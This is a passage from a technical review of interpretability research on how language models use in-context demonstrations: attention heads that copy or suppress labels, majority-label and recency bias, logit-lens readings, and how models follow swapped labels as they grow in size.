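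Readers and the repeat signal also appeared in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The effect of the strongest reader fell from 22% of the margin in the smallest model to 15% in the largest, so larger models depended less on any one reader. In OLMo-2, whose developers publish intermediate versions from training, copying repeated labels appeared first, followed by withholding a label when none had repeated. Matching by class appeared last, as it did in Reddy's small network. The seven-billion-weight model could match by class after at most 630 billion tokens of training, but the one-billion-weight model never learned to.

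Gao and Gao's paper is a recent preprint that covers a narrow setting. The main results come from two classes, short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations, and the largest model has eight billion weights. The main prompts contained equal numbers of demonstrations from each class, so, like Crosbie and Shutova's, they don't show how much an unequal mix of labels biases a model toward the wrong label.

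## Why do frequent and recent labels get more weight?

Reader heads attend more to labels whose examples match the query's class, but they also attend to the others. If a prompt has six positive reviews and two negative ones, a negative ninth review matches only two of the eight labels. Each "positive" label may get less attention than each "negative" one, but the six together may still get more than the two. Which group gets more depends on how strongly the heads favour matching labels.

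### A formula for attention to matching labels

Gao and Gao described this competition with one expression. It follows from the softmax if all matching labels have the same score and all non-matching labels share another:

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

- m is the share of the head's attention that goes to matching labels.
- N is the number of labels in the demonstrations, and n is how many of them match the query's class.
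- L is the score of a matching label minus the score of a non-matching one, in nats.
- S is the score of the attention sink, also relative to a non-matching label.
- r is the combined weight of all other positions, such as the words of the reviews.

A non-matching label therefore has weight 1 and a matching label e^L. L, S and r are constants that differ between heads. One can estimate only the sum r + e^S, because r and e^S never appear separately.

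To estimate the constants, Gao and Gao used prompts with twelve demonstrations split equally among two, three, four or six classes, so that six, four, three or two labels matched. Among heads that put at least 3% of their attention on labels, the formula came within 10 percentage points of the measured share for 127 of 140 in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. That margin is easy to meet for a head that puts only a few percent of its attention on matching labels. The constants also predicted attention in prompts with one label per class, with median errors of 7 points in Qwen and 4 in Llama.

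The most selective attention heads show the effect of frequency most clearly. They put about 45% of their attention on matching labels when there were two, and 60% to 80% when there were six, so tripling the number of matching labels multiplied those labels' total share by 1.3 to 1.8.

### Two matching labels against six

If we ignore the sink and the other positions, the share of label attention that goes to matching labels is n·e^L / (n·e^L + N − n). With two matching and six non-matching labels, this becomes 2e^L / (2e^L + 6). The table shows how much of the label attention goes to "negative" for different values of L:

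| L | Unfavourable review, four labels of each kind | Unfavourable review, six positive and two negative | Favourable review, four of each kind | Favourable review, six positive and two negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 31% | 43% | 20% |
| ln 3 (1.10) | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 12% | 4% |

At L = 0, the head is the literal copier described earlier, which attends equally to all labels. At L = ln 3, each "negative" label gets three times as much attention as each "positive" one, but there are a third as many of them, so the two groups get equal attention in total. The two "negative" labels get most of the attention only when L is above ln 3.

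A single reader in Qwen3-4B typically favours matching labels by only 0.2 to 0.4 nats, so it would give the six "positive" labels about 70% of its label attention even for an unfavourable review. The sharpest readers favour matching labels more strongly. A head that puts 80% of its attention on six matching labels out of twelve leaves at most 20% for the other six, so its L must be at least ln 4, or 1.39.

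To turn attention into a margin, let g again be the number of nats by which a head would raise the margin if it copied only "negative". With g = 2.77 and L = ln 3, the margin falls from 1.39 to 0 on the unfavourable review, as in the invented example, and from −1.39 to −2.22 on the favourable one. Both margins move toward "positive", but the gap between them shrinks from 2.77 to 2.22 nats. A selective head that attends to an unequal mix of labels therefore produces a pull and also tells the two reviews apart slightly less well.

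These figures are an illustration, because Gao and Gao's balanced prompts never contained two labels of one kind and six of another. Attention also doesn't determine the model's answer by itself, because a head's effect depends on the values it copies, and later layers can amplify or counteract that effect.

### When the pull is reasonable

The same calculation looks like Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior odds. The ratio of attention on matching labels to attention on non-matching ones is

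n / (N − n) · e^L

The first factor is the odds of the query's class before reading the review, taken from the demonstrations. The second would be the evidence in the review if e^L equalled how many times more likely the review's words are in that class than in the other. Changing the demonstrations from four labels of each class to two of the query's class and six of the other divides the odds by three, whatever the value of L. A sensible reader should make the same adjustment if the demonstrations are a fair sample.

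A sensible reader would still call a clearly hostile review negative. If its wording were 50 times more likely in an unfavourable review than in a favourable one, the odds for "negative" would be 50/3, or about 17 to 1. A head with L = 0.3 multiplies the prior odds by only 1.35. On this view, majority label bias comes more from giving too little weight to the review than from counting the labels. The bias can also arise when the demonstrations' labels provide no information about how common each class is among the queries.

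### A similarity-weighted vote

Statisticians know this kind of calculation as kernel regression. It predicts an unknown value y for a new case x by averaging the known values of other cases, with more weight on similar ones:

ŷ = Σ y(i) K(x, x(i)) / Σ K(x, x(i))

K is the kernel, a function that measures similarity. If "negative" counts as 1 and "positive" as 0, and similarity is 3 between reviews of the same class and 1 between reviews of different classes, the result for the unfavourable review is 6/12, or 0.5, as in the table. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) points out that ordinary attention is a kernel regression of this type, with exp(q·k/√d) as its kernel.

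*Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (2023), by Han, Wang and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to expect such a vote. They assumed that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which each word depends on a hidden state that changes from step to step. They proved that the ideal prediction then approaches a kernel regression as the number of demonstrations grows, with a remaining error that depends on how much the task's texts differ from the training text. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, so it doesn't show that a trained transformer works this way.

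They tested the idea on film reviews with GPT-J. For each attention head, they averaged the demonstrations' labels, weighted by the head's attention. For some heads in layers 16 to 21, this average matched the model's answer up to 89.2% of the time and the correct label up to 86.4%.

The agreement is less impressive given that GPT-J itself got 89.6% of the reviews right. If the vote and the model made unrelated mistakes, they would still agree about 79% of the time. The figures also come from the best of GPT-J's 448 heads. Some heads collect information that resembles the model's answer, but the researchers didn't alter those heads to test whether the answer depended on them.

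### Removing a demonstration

Experiments with unequal labels can test the vote more directly. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) used Llama-7B and GPT-J on five classification tasks with the labels "foo" and "bar". Each prompt had two demonstrations with one label, then two with the other, and then the query. They found twelve influential heads in each model, six that raise "foo" and six that raise "bar".

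Zeroing these heads reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, but that average covers only queries whose correct label matched the heads removed. Without the "foo" heads, Llama-7B answered "bar" almost every time, so it got almost no "foo" queries right while its accuracy on "bar" queries rose from 89.0% to 99.2%. These heads therefore determine which label word the model tends to output, and the effect of removing them is weaker evidence about its general ability to learn from examples.

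To study majority label bias, Yu and Ananiadou took prompts whose correct answer was "foo" and deleted the last demonstration, leaving two labelled "bar" and one labelled "foo". In both models, total attention to "foo" labels then fell in the "foo" heads, and total attention to "bar" labels rose in the "bar" heads. They concluded that a frequent label gets more weight because the attention on all its copies adds up.

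The voting explanation predicts this result, but any softmax would tend to produce it, because deleting one of the positions that share a head's attention removes that position's contribution and leaves more attention for the rest. The deleted demonstration was also the most recent, so the change made "foo" both rarer and less recent.

Another of their tests avoids the second problem. They built balanced prompts with two to four examples per label in random order, then deleted one example at random. Queries whose answer was "foo" became harder when a "foo" example was missing and easier when a "bar" example was missing, except in GPT-J on financial news. Amplifying what the heads copied from the rarer label reduced these changes by 29% in Llama and 15% in GPT-J. However, strengthening the rarer label could offset a bias from any source, so the improvement does not prove that attention caused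 the bias.

### When more labels bring no more attention

Gao and Gao's formula failed on longer prompts. They took each head's constants from prompts with twelve demonstrations and used them to predict its attention in prompts with eighteen. The median error was 15 percentage points in Qwen and 13 in Llama, above the limit of 7 they had set. The formula overestimated attention to matching labels for 92% to 94% of the heads.

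One cause is the attention sink. Suppose L is ln 3, so each matching label has a weight of 3 and each non-matching label a weight of 1, and suppose the sink and the other positions have a combined weight of 12. With six matching and six non-matching labels, the matching ones get 18/36 of the attention (50%). With nine of each, the formula predicts 27/48 (56%), because the labels' weight has grown while the sink's has stayed the same. In the actual models, the sink's share of attention did not shrink. It was 34% to 36% for the sharpest readers in Qwen at both lengths, and 42% to 45% for those in Llama.

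The prediction held r constant, but r should grow with prompt length because a longer prompt also contains more words outside the labels. That error alone would make the formula predict too high a value, but it can't explain why the sink's share stayed constant. The sink is still a single position, so its score relative to the others must have risen.

The total attention on matching labels was nearly fixed too. One head in layer 29 of Qwen put 18% of its attention on them when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so the average share per label fell from 3.0% to 2.1%.

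How far this undermines counting depends on which prompts the figures compare. If the prompts had six matching labels out of twelve and nine out of eighteen, the proportion stayed at half, and a vote that divides a fixed total among the labels would give the same result. If both prompts had eighteen labels, the matching class grew from a third of the labels to half with almost no gain in attention, so this head would not be voting in proportion to frequency.

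Suppose a head gave matching labels a combined 18% of its attention, regardless of how many there were. For an unfavourable review, two "negative" labels would get 9% each, while for a favourable review, six "positive" labels would get 3% each. The rarer label would be at no disadvantage when it matched, so any pull toward "positive" would have to come from the attention given to non-matching labels or from elsewhere in the network. Explanations based on label counts therefore still lack a measurement they need, of how such heads divide their attention when the total number of labels stays fixed and only the mix changes.

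For now, the formula describes prompts with twelve or fewer demonstrations in balanced classes well. We can't infer from it that doubling the count of every label would double the pull, and even the original expression rises more slowly as matching labels accumulate.

### Why later labels attract more attention

A plain similarity-weighted vote ignores the order of the demonstrations, since a sum is the same in any order. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their account cannot explain why reordering the demonstrations changes the answer. For order to matter, position has to affect the weights, and in transformers it can. Llama, Qwen3 and GPT-J, for example, rotate each query and key vector by an angle that depends on its position before comparing them, so a label's score depends partly on how far back it is.

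To measure the effect of position, Yu and Ananiadou moved the two "foo" demonstrations from the end of the prompt to the beginning while keeping "foo" as the correct answer. The "foo" heads then attended less to "foo", and the "bar" heads attended more to "bar". Removing the effect of position from these heads shifted attention from labels near the end of the prompt to earlier ones, as expected if position had favoured the later labels.

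Some difference between the two orders remained. The researchers suggest that earlier layers also give more weight to recent demonstrations when they gather information at the end of the prompt, so the later heads compare the labels with a state that already reflects the last examples more strongly. Removing position from the twelve heads reduced the variation in accuracy across orders by 23.4% in Llama and 10.6% in GPT-J, so most of the sensitivity to order had other causes or reached the answer through other heads.

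In their main prompts, the correct label was always the most recent one, so a model that only repeated the last label would have scored 100%. The reversed prompts are important because they were the only ones in which class and recency favoured different labels.

Gao and Gao found that the score in Qwen's readers rose by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, which gives the last label 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an otherwise equal first one. This increase is larger than the typical reader's preference for the right class, which is 0.2 to 0.4 nats. *UniBias* (2024) similarly traced recency bias to particular heads that favour the last example in the prompt.

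In the film-review prompt with L = 0.3, the two "negative" labels get 31% of the label attention if position has no effect. With a steady rise of 0.85 nats, they would get about 42% if they came last and 21% if they came first.

Such a rise is still too small to explain why GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews "negative" after seeing three positive reviews and then one negative one. The last of four labels would get 36% of the label attention if class played no role. To outweigh three earlier labels with equal scores, its score would have to exceed theirs by more than ln 3, or 1.10 nats. GPT-3's attention may favour recent labels more steeply, or later layers may amplify a smaller difference. A steady preference for later labels also cannot explain why alternating labels made some models less likely to answer with the last one.

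### One wrong example among eight

A minority of examples can also determine a model's answer without being recent. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested this with two tasks that models could not solve without demonstrations. Models had to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used in one task, and what made-up words meant in the other, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". The researchers then gave a single demonstration the wrong answer.

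Across two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, this reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. When the change turned a right answer on the arithmetic task into a wrong one, the new answer used the wrong example's operation 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Most of these errors therefore came from applying the wrong example's rule rather than from answering at random.

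An equal vote can't produce this result, because the other seven examples would outvote the one. In a vote weighted by attention, the single example would need a score at least ln 7, or 1.95 nats, above each of the others to win. That is more than twice the largest advantage that Gao and Gao measured between the first label and the last. However, the attention heads they studied copied labels, while the arithmetic task requires the model to infer an operation and apply it to new numbers, so attention to the labels only partly determines the answer.

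A wrong example did more damage in some positions than in others, although every demonstration was equally informative. To find attention heads that could cause this, Jiao and colleagues scored each head by multiplying how much it attended to a position by how much its output changed when the example there became wrong. High-scoring heads, which they call vulnerability heads, were mostly in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-4B. A separate group of heads in late layers, the susceptible heads, showed the largest drop in support for the correct rule when the wrong example appeared.

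Ablating either group often improved accuracy, while ablating random heads reduced it. The size of the improvement varied widely:

| Model | Best result without vulnerability heads | Best result without susceptible heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5% | +10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% |

These are relative changes in performance on the arithmetic task, for the best of three group sizes. The gains above 10% come from two of the smaller models, and in Qwen3-4B the identified heads account for little of the problem. Ablating the vulnerability heads also made the effect of a wrong example somewhat more even across positions, which supports a link between uneven attention and sensitivity to order.

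### Heads that hold the last label back

Readers favour recent labels, but the model doesn't always follow the last one. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found 24 brake heads in layers 22 to 34 that lower the score of the label the model saw most recently. When they ablated all 24, the model preferred whichever label came last, and the margin in favour of the correct label rose by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling. Ablating 24 random heads raised the margin by 0.22 nats.

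Ablating the brakes raises the average margin by 1.39 nats, which means that they suppress the correct label wherever it appears. In a balanced prompt with randomly ordered demonstrations, the last label is correct about half the time. A head that only worked against the last label would lower the margin in those cases and raise it in the others, so ablating it would leave the average about the same. The 1.39 nats therefore doesn't measure the correction for recency. The brakes make the model less confident as well as less biased toward recent labels.

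The balance between readers and brakes changes with prompt length. With six demonstrations, the brakes push against recent labels, while with twelve they roughly cancel the readers' preference for them. A model can therefore show contrast with a short prompt and almost no recency effect with a longer one. Even with twelve demonstrations, the model is neutral only on average, and reordering them changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

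In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao found that ablating any single head changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats. Ablating the 24 strongest candidates for heads that lower the margin raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. In SmolLM3, three heads account for most of the effect of order.

Brakes also exist in smaller and larger Qwen3 models, but their strength doesn't grow steadily with size. Gao and Gao ablated heads one by one in the upper half of each model and added up the effects of the ablations that significantly raised the margin. The total was 0.82 nats for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 1.21 for 1.7 billion, 3.76 for 4 billion and 3.27 for 8 billion.

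The origin of the brakes is unclear. Gao and Gao expected further training on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen them, because following the last label should hurt performance on those prompts. After 400 training steps, ablating the brakes had about the same effect whether the training prompts contained many demonstrations (+1.32 nats) or few (+1.44). In both cases, the model had instead become about three times as dependent on its readers.

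### Copy suppression

Researchers had already found heads of this kind that act on ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one in the 12-layer model GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. This prediction causes the head to attend back to "love" and lower its logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction.

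The head's weights fit this description closely. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. For 95.7%, when the model was about to predict a token, the head gave that same token its highest attention score. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. On ordinary web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output, measured against the output with the head removed entirely.

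Copy suppression could explain how the brakes counteract recency without any head that detects which label came last. The readers give the last label extra weight, which makes the model more likely to repeat it, so a head that suppresses whatever the model is about to repeat would suppress that label most. The same head would also suppress the correct label when the readers had retrieved it, which fits the large increase in the margin after ablation.

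Gao and Gao group the brakes with these heads because both lower a label that other heads are copying. They did not show that the same thing triggers both. One could test this by patching the readers' outputs to favour the other label while keeping the demonstrations in the same order. The brakes would switch to lowering the newly favoured label if they respond to the prediction, but would keep lowering the last label if they respond to its position.

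Suppression of this kind also distorts ablation experiments. When the heads that copy a word are removed, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so the word's score falls by less than the copying heads contributed. In GPT-2 Small, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation in a task where the model continues a sentence with "John" or "Mary". If the brakes work the same way, ablating Qwen's readers understates their importance in the intact model.

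McDougall and colleagues offer several speculative reasons why training might produce heads that suppress copying. A word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, so early layers may learn to copy too readily, and later heads may correct them. Suppression may also protect the model from confident mistakes, which training penalizes heavily. Most heads in GPT-2 Small increased its overconfidence, while the head they studied reduced it. Liu found that some heads promote labels instead of suppressing them.

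### A late push toward the frequent label?

Feed-forward layers can also favour a label, although they can only act on information that attention has already moved to the end of the prompt. *UniBias* identifies feed-forward vectors that make certain label words more likely regardless of the input, which is vanilla-label bias rather than priming.

Gao and Gao propose that the last feed-forward layers in Qwen3-4B act as a prior toward the label seen most often. With twelve demonstrations, these layers lowered the correct label's margin by 0.11 nats, to 0.68. When the researchers changed the class so that the other label became correct, the original label's margin fell by 1.33 nats, while these layers moved by 0.25 nats in the opposite direction, reducing the fall.

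These measurements show that the feed-forward layers oppose the leading label, but they don't link this opposition to frequency, because the prompts contained six labels of each kind. The layers could simply have been reducing whatever difference they received by about a seventh. They removed 14% of the 0.79-nat lead that the rest of the network gave the correct label. When the rest of the network then shifted the margin by −1.58 nats, they cancelled 16% of that shift.

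A prompt with six positive and two negative reviews would distinguish the two explanations. If the layers boost the more frequent label, they should raise the score of "positive" whether the query is favourable or unfavourable. If they only reduce the leading label's advantage, they should lower the score of "positive" whenever it leads, regardless of how often it has appeared.

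## Does the model work out the right answer and then override it?

After demonstrations with wrong labels, the logit lens can show the right answer scoring above the wrong one in a model's middle layers but below it by the last layer. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) found this pattern in eleven models with up to 20 billion weights. The model may work out the right answer and then override it to match the demonstrations. Alternatively, the query and the demonstrations may each add to a label's score, with the demonstrations' contribution coming in later layers.

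### Wrong labels and late layers

Halawi and colleagues used 14 text datasets, including film reviews and news, with up to 40 demonstrations per prompt. They compared correct labels with swapped ones, where, for example, every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate after swapped labels than after correct ones. On tasks with more than two classes, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the demonstrations gave to the query's class, so it was following the examples rather than guessing.

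The labels were balanced, and the accuracy measure corrected for any general preference for one of them, so the experiment tests how models look up a label by class and provides little evidence about majority label bias. The "right" answer here is also just the one that fits the ordinary meaning of the label words, so a model that calls a favourable review "negative" after 40 examples labelled that way has learned the rule in its prompt.

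In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, lens accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt up to about layer 13 and then diverged. After exchanged labels, the lens at layer 16 was more accurate than the model's final answer on all but one dataset. To see which late components were responsible, Halawi and colleagues set their outputs to zero. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

| Model | Exchanged labels, intact | Without late attention heads | Without late feed-forward layers | Correct labels, intact | Without late attention heads |
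|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads helped about as much as removing the late layers entirely. Removing the heads reduced the gap between correct and exchanged labels from 28.1 points to 16.9, so more than half of it remained. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, removing the late heads didn't help at all.

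They then looked for individual heads, using a made-up task in which names of objects had labels such as "sport" and "animal". Each head got a score:

score = attention to labels of the query's class − (attention to all other labels) / (number of labels − 1)

Ablating the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with exchanged labels by 38.9% on average across the 14 datasets. It only slightly reduced accuracy after correct labels. Ablating random heads made little difference. When only half of the labels were wrong, ablating the same five heads narrowed the gap by only 15%. On the made-up task, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's.

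Halawi and colleagues call these false induction heads, but the score measures what a reader head does with any labels, true or false. They also suggest that models often process normal and unwanted behaviour differently, because removing the heads hurt performance so little when the labels were correct. The same asymmetry would appear if the model simply added the demonstrations' influence to that of the words' meaning. Suppose the meaning favours the right label by 2 nats and the demonstrations add 2.5 nats to whichever label they show. The right label then leads by 4.5 nats when the demonstrations are labelled correctly and trails by 0.5 when their labels are exchanged. If the demonstrations' contribution is halved, the right label leads by 3.25 and 0.75 nats respectively. The answer changes only in the prompt with exchanged labels, although the heads did the same thing in both.

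In another test, they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", and the lens no longer did better than chance in the middle layers after wrong demonstrations. The middle layers' lead therefore depended on label words that already had a meaning. With "A" and "B", the model had only the prompt to tell it which label was right.

### Eight "cat" labels, layer by layer

Liu applied the lens to the more extreme case in which all eight demonstrations say "cat" and the query describes a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly 100% of queries at layers 9 to 11, but for 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overwrites it.

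The balanced prompts cast doubt on this. Their readings also reached nearly 100% in the middle layers, then fell to 49%. If a high reading in the middle layers means the model has the answer, its late layers discard that answer about half the time even when the demonstrations are balanced and correctly labelled.

A simpler possibility is that the lens favours "dog" over "cat" at those layers whichever animal is described. Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a lens that always favoured "dog" would also give 100%. Liu argues that comparing the two kinds of prompt removes any bias of the lens, because both use the same lens and the same words. The comparison can show that the prompts diverge in the late layers, but showing that the middle layers have identified the animal would require descriptions of cats as well.

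Even an accurate lens reading wouldn't establish that the model held an answer. Halawi and colleagues make a fair case that the lens is more informative than a trained probe, because it reads the state along the directions the model uses for its output. But the residual stream is a running sum, so the lens shows only the total so far. Suppose the description of the query adds 2 nats in favour of "dog" by layer 10, and the labels then add 5 nats in favour of "cat". The lens shows +2 and later −3. If the labels' contribution came first, the final margin would be the same, but the lens would never show "dog" ahead. The change of sign reflects the order in which the contributions were added.

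Liu also argues that no Bayesian calculation would compute the correct answer and then discard it. But a Bayesian calculation that takes in the description before the labels could pass through the same values. Eight identical labels are evidence for "cat", so adding them should move the intermediate result toward that answer.

One could test whether the middle state contains a usable answer by copying the last position's state at layer 10 from the run with eight "cat" labels into a prompt with balanced labels and a meaningless description. If the model then answered "dog" when the copied state came from a dog description and "cat" when it came from a cat description, the state would contain something that later layers can use as an answer.

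### Patching restores the answer, ablation doesn't

Liu's patching experiments used Pythia-1B, which also has 16 layers. For each query, Liu took the attention outputs at the last position from a run with balanced labels and put them into the run with eight "cat" labels. Doing this in layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the balanced run. The measure was

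recovery = (P(dog) after patching − P(dog) with eight "cat" labels) / (P(dog) with balanced labels − P(dog) with eight "cat" labels)

Average recovery was 98.4% (95% interval: 84% to 112%). Across all 560 possible sets of three layers, mean recovery was 18%, and only one set did better than these three layers. The result also held for demonstration orders that Liu had set aside, although every order used the same eight demonstrations.

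Liu then patched individual attention heads. Patching the best one recovered 16.7% of the difference, the best two 39.1% and the best four 87.6%. Patching eight recovered 129.8%, so "dog" became more likely than in the balanced run.

Ablating the suspected heads had no such effect. When Liu set their outputs to zero, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy after balanced labels fell. The paper is inconsistent about which heads these were. In the results section, Liu describes ablating two heads found by measuring direct contributions to the logits, only one of which is among the four best in the patching test. In the discussion, Liu instead reports that ablating those four did not reduce the effect.

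*From Approximation to Emergence* calls for evidence of both sufficiency and necessity. Here the heads are sufficient to restore the balanced run's behaviour, but they are not necessary for the model to favour "cat". Liu attributes this to redundancy, in which other heads take over when some are missing.

Patching and ablation also change the margin by different amounts. Suppose that four heads each lower the margin for "dog" by 1 nat after eight "cat" labels and raise it by 1 nat after balanced ones, while the rest of the network lowers it by 2 nats. The margin with eight "cat" labels is then −6. Patching the four heads changes their total from −4 to +4 and brings the margin to +2. Ablating them by setting their outputs to zero brings it only to −2, so "cat" still wins even if no backup heads compensate. Ablation only stops the heads from copying "cat", while patching also adds what they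 copy from the "dog" labels in the balanced prompt.

Patching can't show that the model had worked out "dog" before something overrode it, because the patched outputs come from a prompt whose labels include "dog" and so bring in information from outside the run being patched. The restored answer is also no better than the balanced run's, which gave "dog" a probability of less than one half.

More layers had to be patched in Llama-3.2-1B. Patching five of its 16 layers recovered 89.2% of the difference, and patching all 16 recovered 100%. The 100% figure, which Liu counts as confirmation, would occur in any transformer, because both prompts end in the same token and earlier text reaches the last position only through attention.

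The five layers were 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15, so three of them lie before or within the stretch where the lens showed "dog" ahead for almost every query. In Pythia-1B, the most important layer was layer 7. The labels were therefore already affecting the sum in the middle of the network, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the correct answer stays intact until the late layers overwrite it.

### Splitting the margin in two

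Gao and Gao measured the two influences separately. They wrote prompts with twelve demonstrations for four pairs of classes, such as animals and food or English and Spanish. One version used the natural labels, so sentences about animals were labelled "animal". The other swapped the labels, so sentences about animals were labelled "food". In both versions, the margin is measured in favour of the label that the demonstrations assign to the query's class.

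If following the demonstrations adds R nats and following the meaning of the words adds P nats, the two work together with natural labels and against each other with exchanged ones:

natural margin = R + P, exchanged margin = R − P

so R = (natural + exchanged) / 2 and P = (natural − exchanged) / 2

Qwen3-4B had a margin of 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with exchanged ones. These margins imply that the demonstrations contributed about 2.87 nats and the meanings of the label words about 2.52. The two contributions were also similar in size in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

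The split is useful, but it doesn't show that the two parts are independent, because any two numbers have a half-sum and a half-difference. With made-up labels, which have no relevant meaning, Qwen3-4B's margin on the same sentences was only 1.62 nats. If the same process produced the demonstration part regardless of the label words, that part should have been about as large with meaningful labels, but it was 77% larger. Gao and Gao attribute this to the 110 additional heads that matter when the labels are words. Many heads seem to copy a familiar word such as "animal" more easily than an arbitrary token.

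The demonstration part depends on the identified heads. Keeping only the full set of 189 identified heads at the last position of Qwen3-4B reduced it by 0.16 nats, which is within the margin of error. Keeping a similar set of random heads instead eliminated it.

They also say that the word-meaning part lies outside this circuit, but the evidence for this is weaker. Removing most of Qwen3-4B's feed-forward layers reduced its margins by about 70% with both natural and made-up labels. The drop was larger in absolute terms with natural labels (3.8 nats, against 1.1 with made-up ones), but the intact margin was larger too, so the difference is weak evidence that these layers have a special role in word meaning.

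A control in the instruction-tuned version of the model, however, suggests that the word-meaning part needs some of the same heads. Keeping only the 189 heads left this part at about 7.6 nats, slightly above its intact value of 6.75, while keeping random heads reduced it to 0.8. This is probably because the model has to bring the query's class to the last position before it can use either the demonstrations or the meaning of the words.

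### Why larger models follow exchanged labels

In 2023, only large models seemed able to follow swapped labels. That year, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations per class and swapped a growing share of the labels. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the swapped ones should fall below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' accuracy changed little, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance.

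Wei and colleagues concluded that overriding the meaning of labels emerges with scale. Gao and Gao's measurements in four sizes of Qwen3 show a more gradual change. All figures except the ratio are in nats:

| Model size | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | Demonstration part (R) | Word-meaning part (P) | P/R | Brakes on word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.73 |
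| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 2.06 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 | 3.61 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 | 4.03 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the contribution from the demonstrations grew by a factor of 3.6 and the contribution from word meaning by a factor of 2.6. The demonstrations already affected the smallest model, but they contributed about as much as word meaning did, so the two cancelled out. Accuracy doesn't show this because it depends only on which label scores higher, so a small change in the balance can look like a new ability.

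The last column sums the effects of all heads that increased the word-meaning part when removed one at a time. Gao and Gao single out this total because it rises with the margin on exchanged labels. But the combined effect of the reader heads also rises, from 2.1 to 5.9 nats. Nearly everything grows across the four models, so we can't tell from the correlation which change matters more. Effects measured one head at a time also may not add up to the effect of the heads acting together.

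*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation that doesn't involve specific heads. It proposes that small models focus on the most important hidden features of a task, while larger ones cover more features, so noise, including wrong labels, affects them more. That could be one reason the demonstration part grows faster, but the Qwen3 measurements don't test it.

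Models also don't start to follow exchanged labels at a fixed size. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, only reached chance, while Qwen3-8B favoured the exchanged label by about a nat on average. Gao and Gao's classes are easy to tell apart, and Qwen3 is a much later model, so size is only one of several differences.

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) argues that models with 1 to 12 billion weights can't override the meaning of labels. His main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero. This rate is the share of answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. Those labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model.

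Krishna Kumar's other figures fit a balance between two influences. With eight exchanged demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the exchanged label for 52.6% of one set of film reviews, and its accuracy by the original labels fell to 47.4%, from 92.5% with correct demonstrations. A single exchanged demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks. Krishna Kumar calls the mixed answers incoherent. They would also be expected if each additional demonstration strengthened the influence of the exchanged labels until it roughly matched that of the original labels, and the details of each review then determined which label the model gave.

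### What instruction tuning changes

Wei and colleagues compared the PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. With all labels swapped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model went below chance. With made-up labels, the tuned models did better than the originals, and the smallest gained 9.6%. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning strengthens both the use of demonstrations and the reliance on word meaning, but has a larger effect on the reliance on word meaning.

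In Qwen3-4B, the demonstration and word-meaning parts show the same growth, with no clear shift in their balance. In the instruction-tuned version, the demonstration part rose from 2.87 to 7.30 nats and the word-meaning part from 2.52 to 6.75. The ratio of word-meaning to demonstration went from 0.88 to 0.92, a change well within measurement uncertainty. The margin with natural labels therefore grew to about 14 nats, while the margin with exchanged labels stayed near zero, at 0.55.

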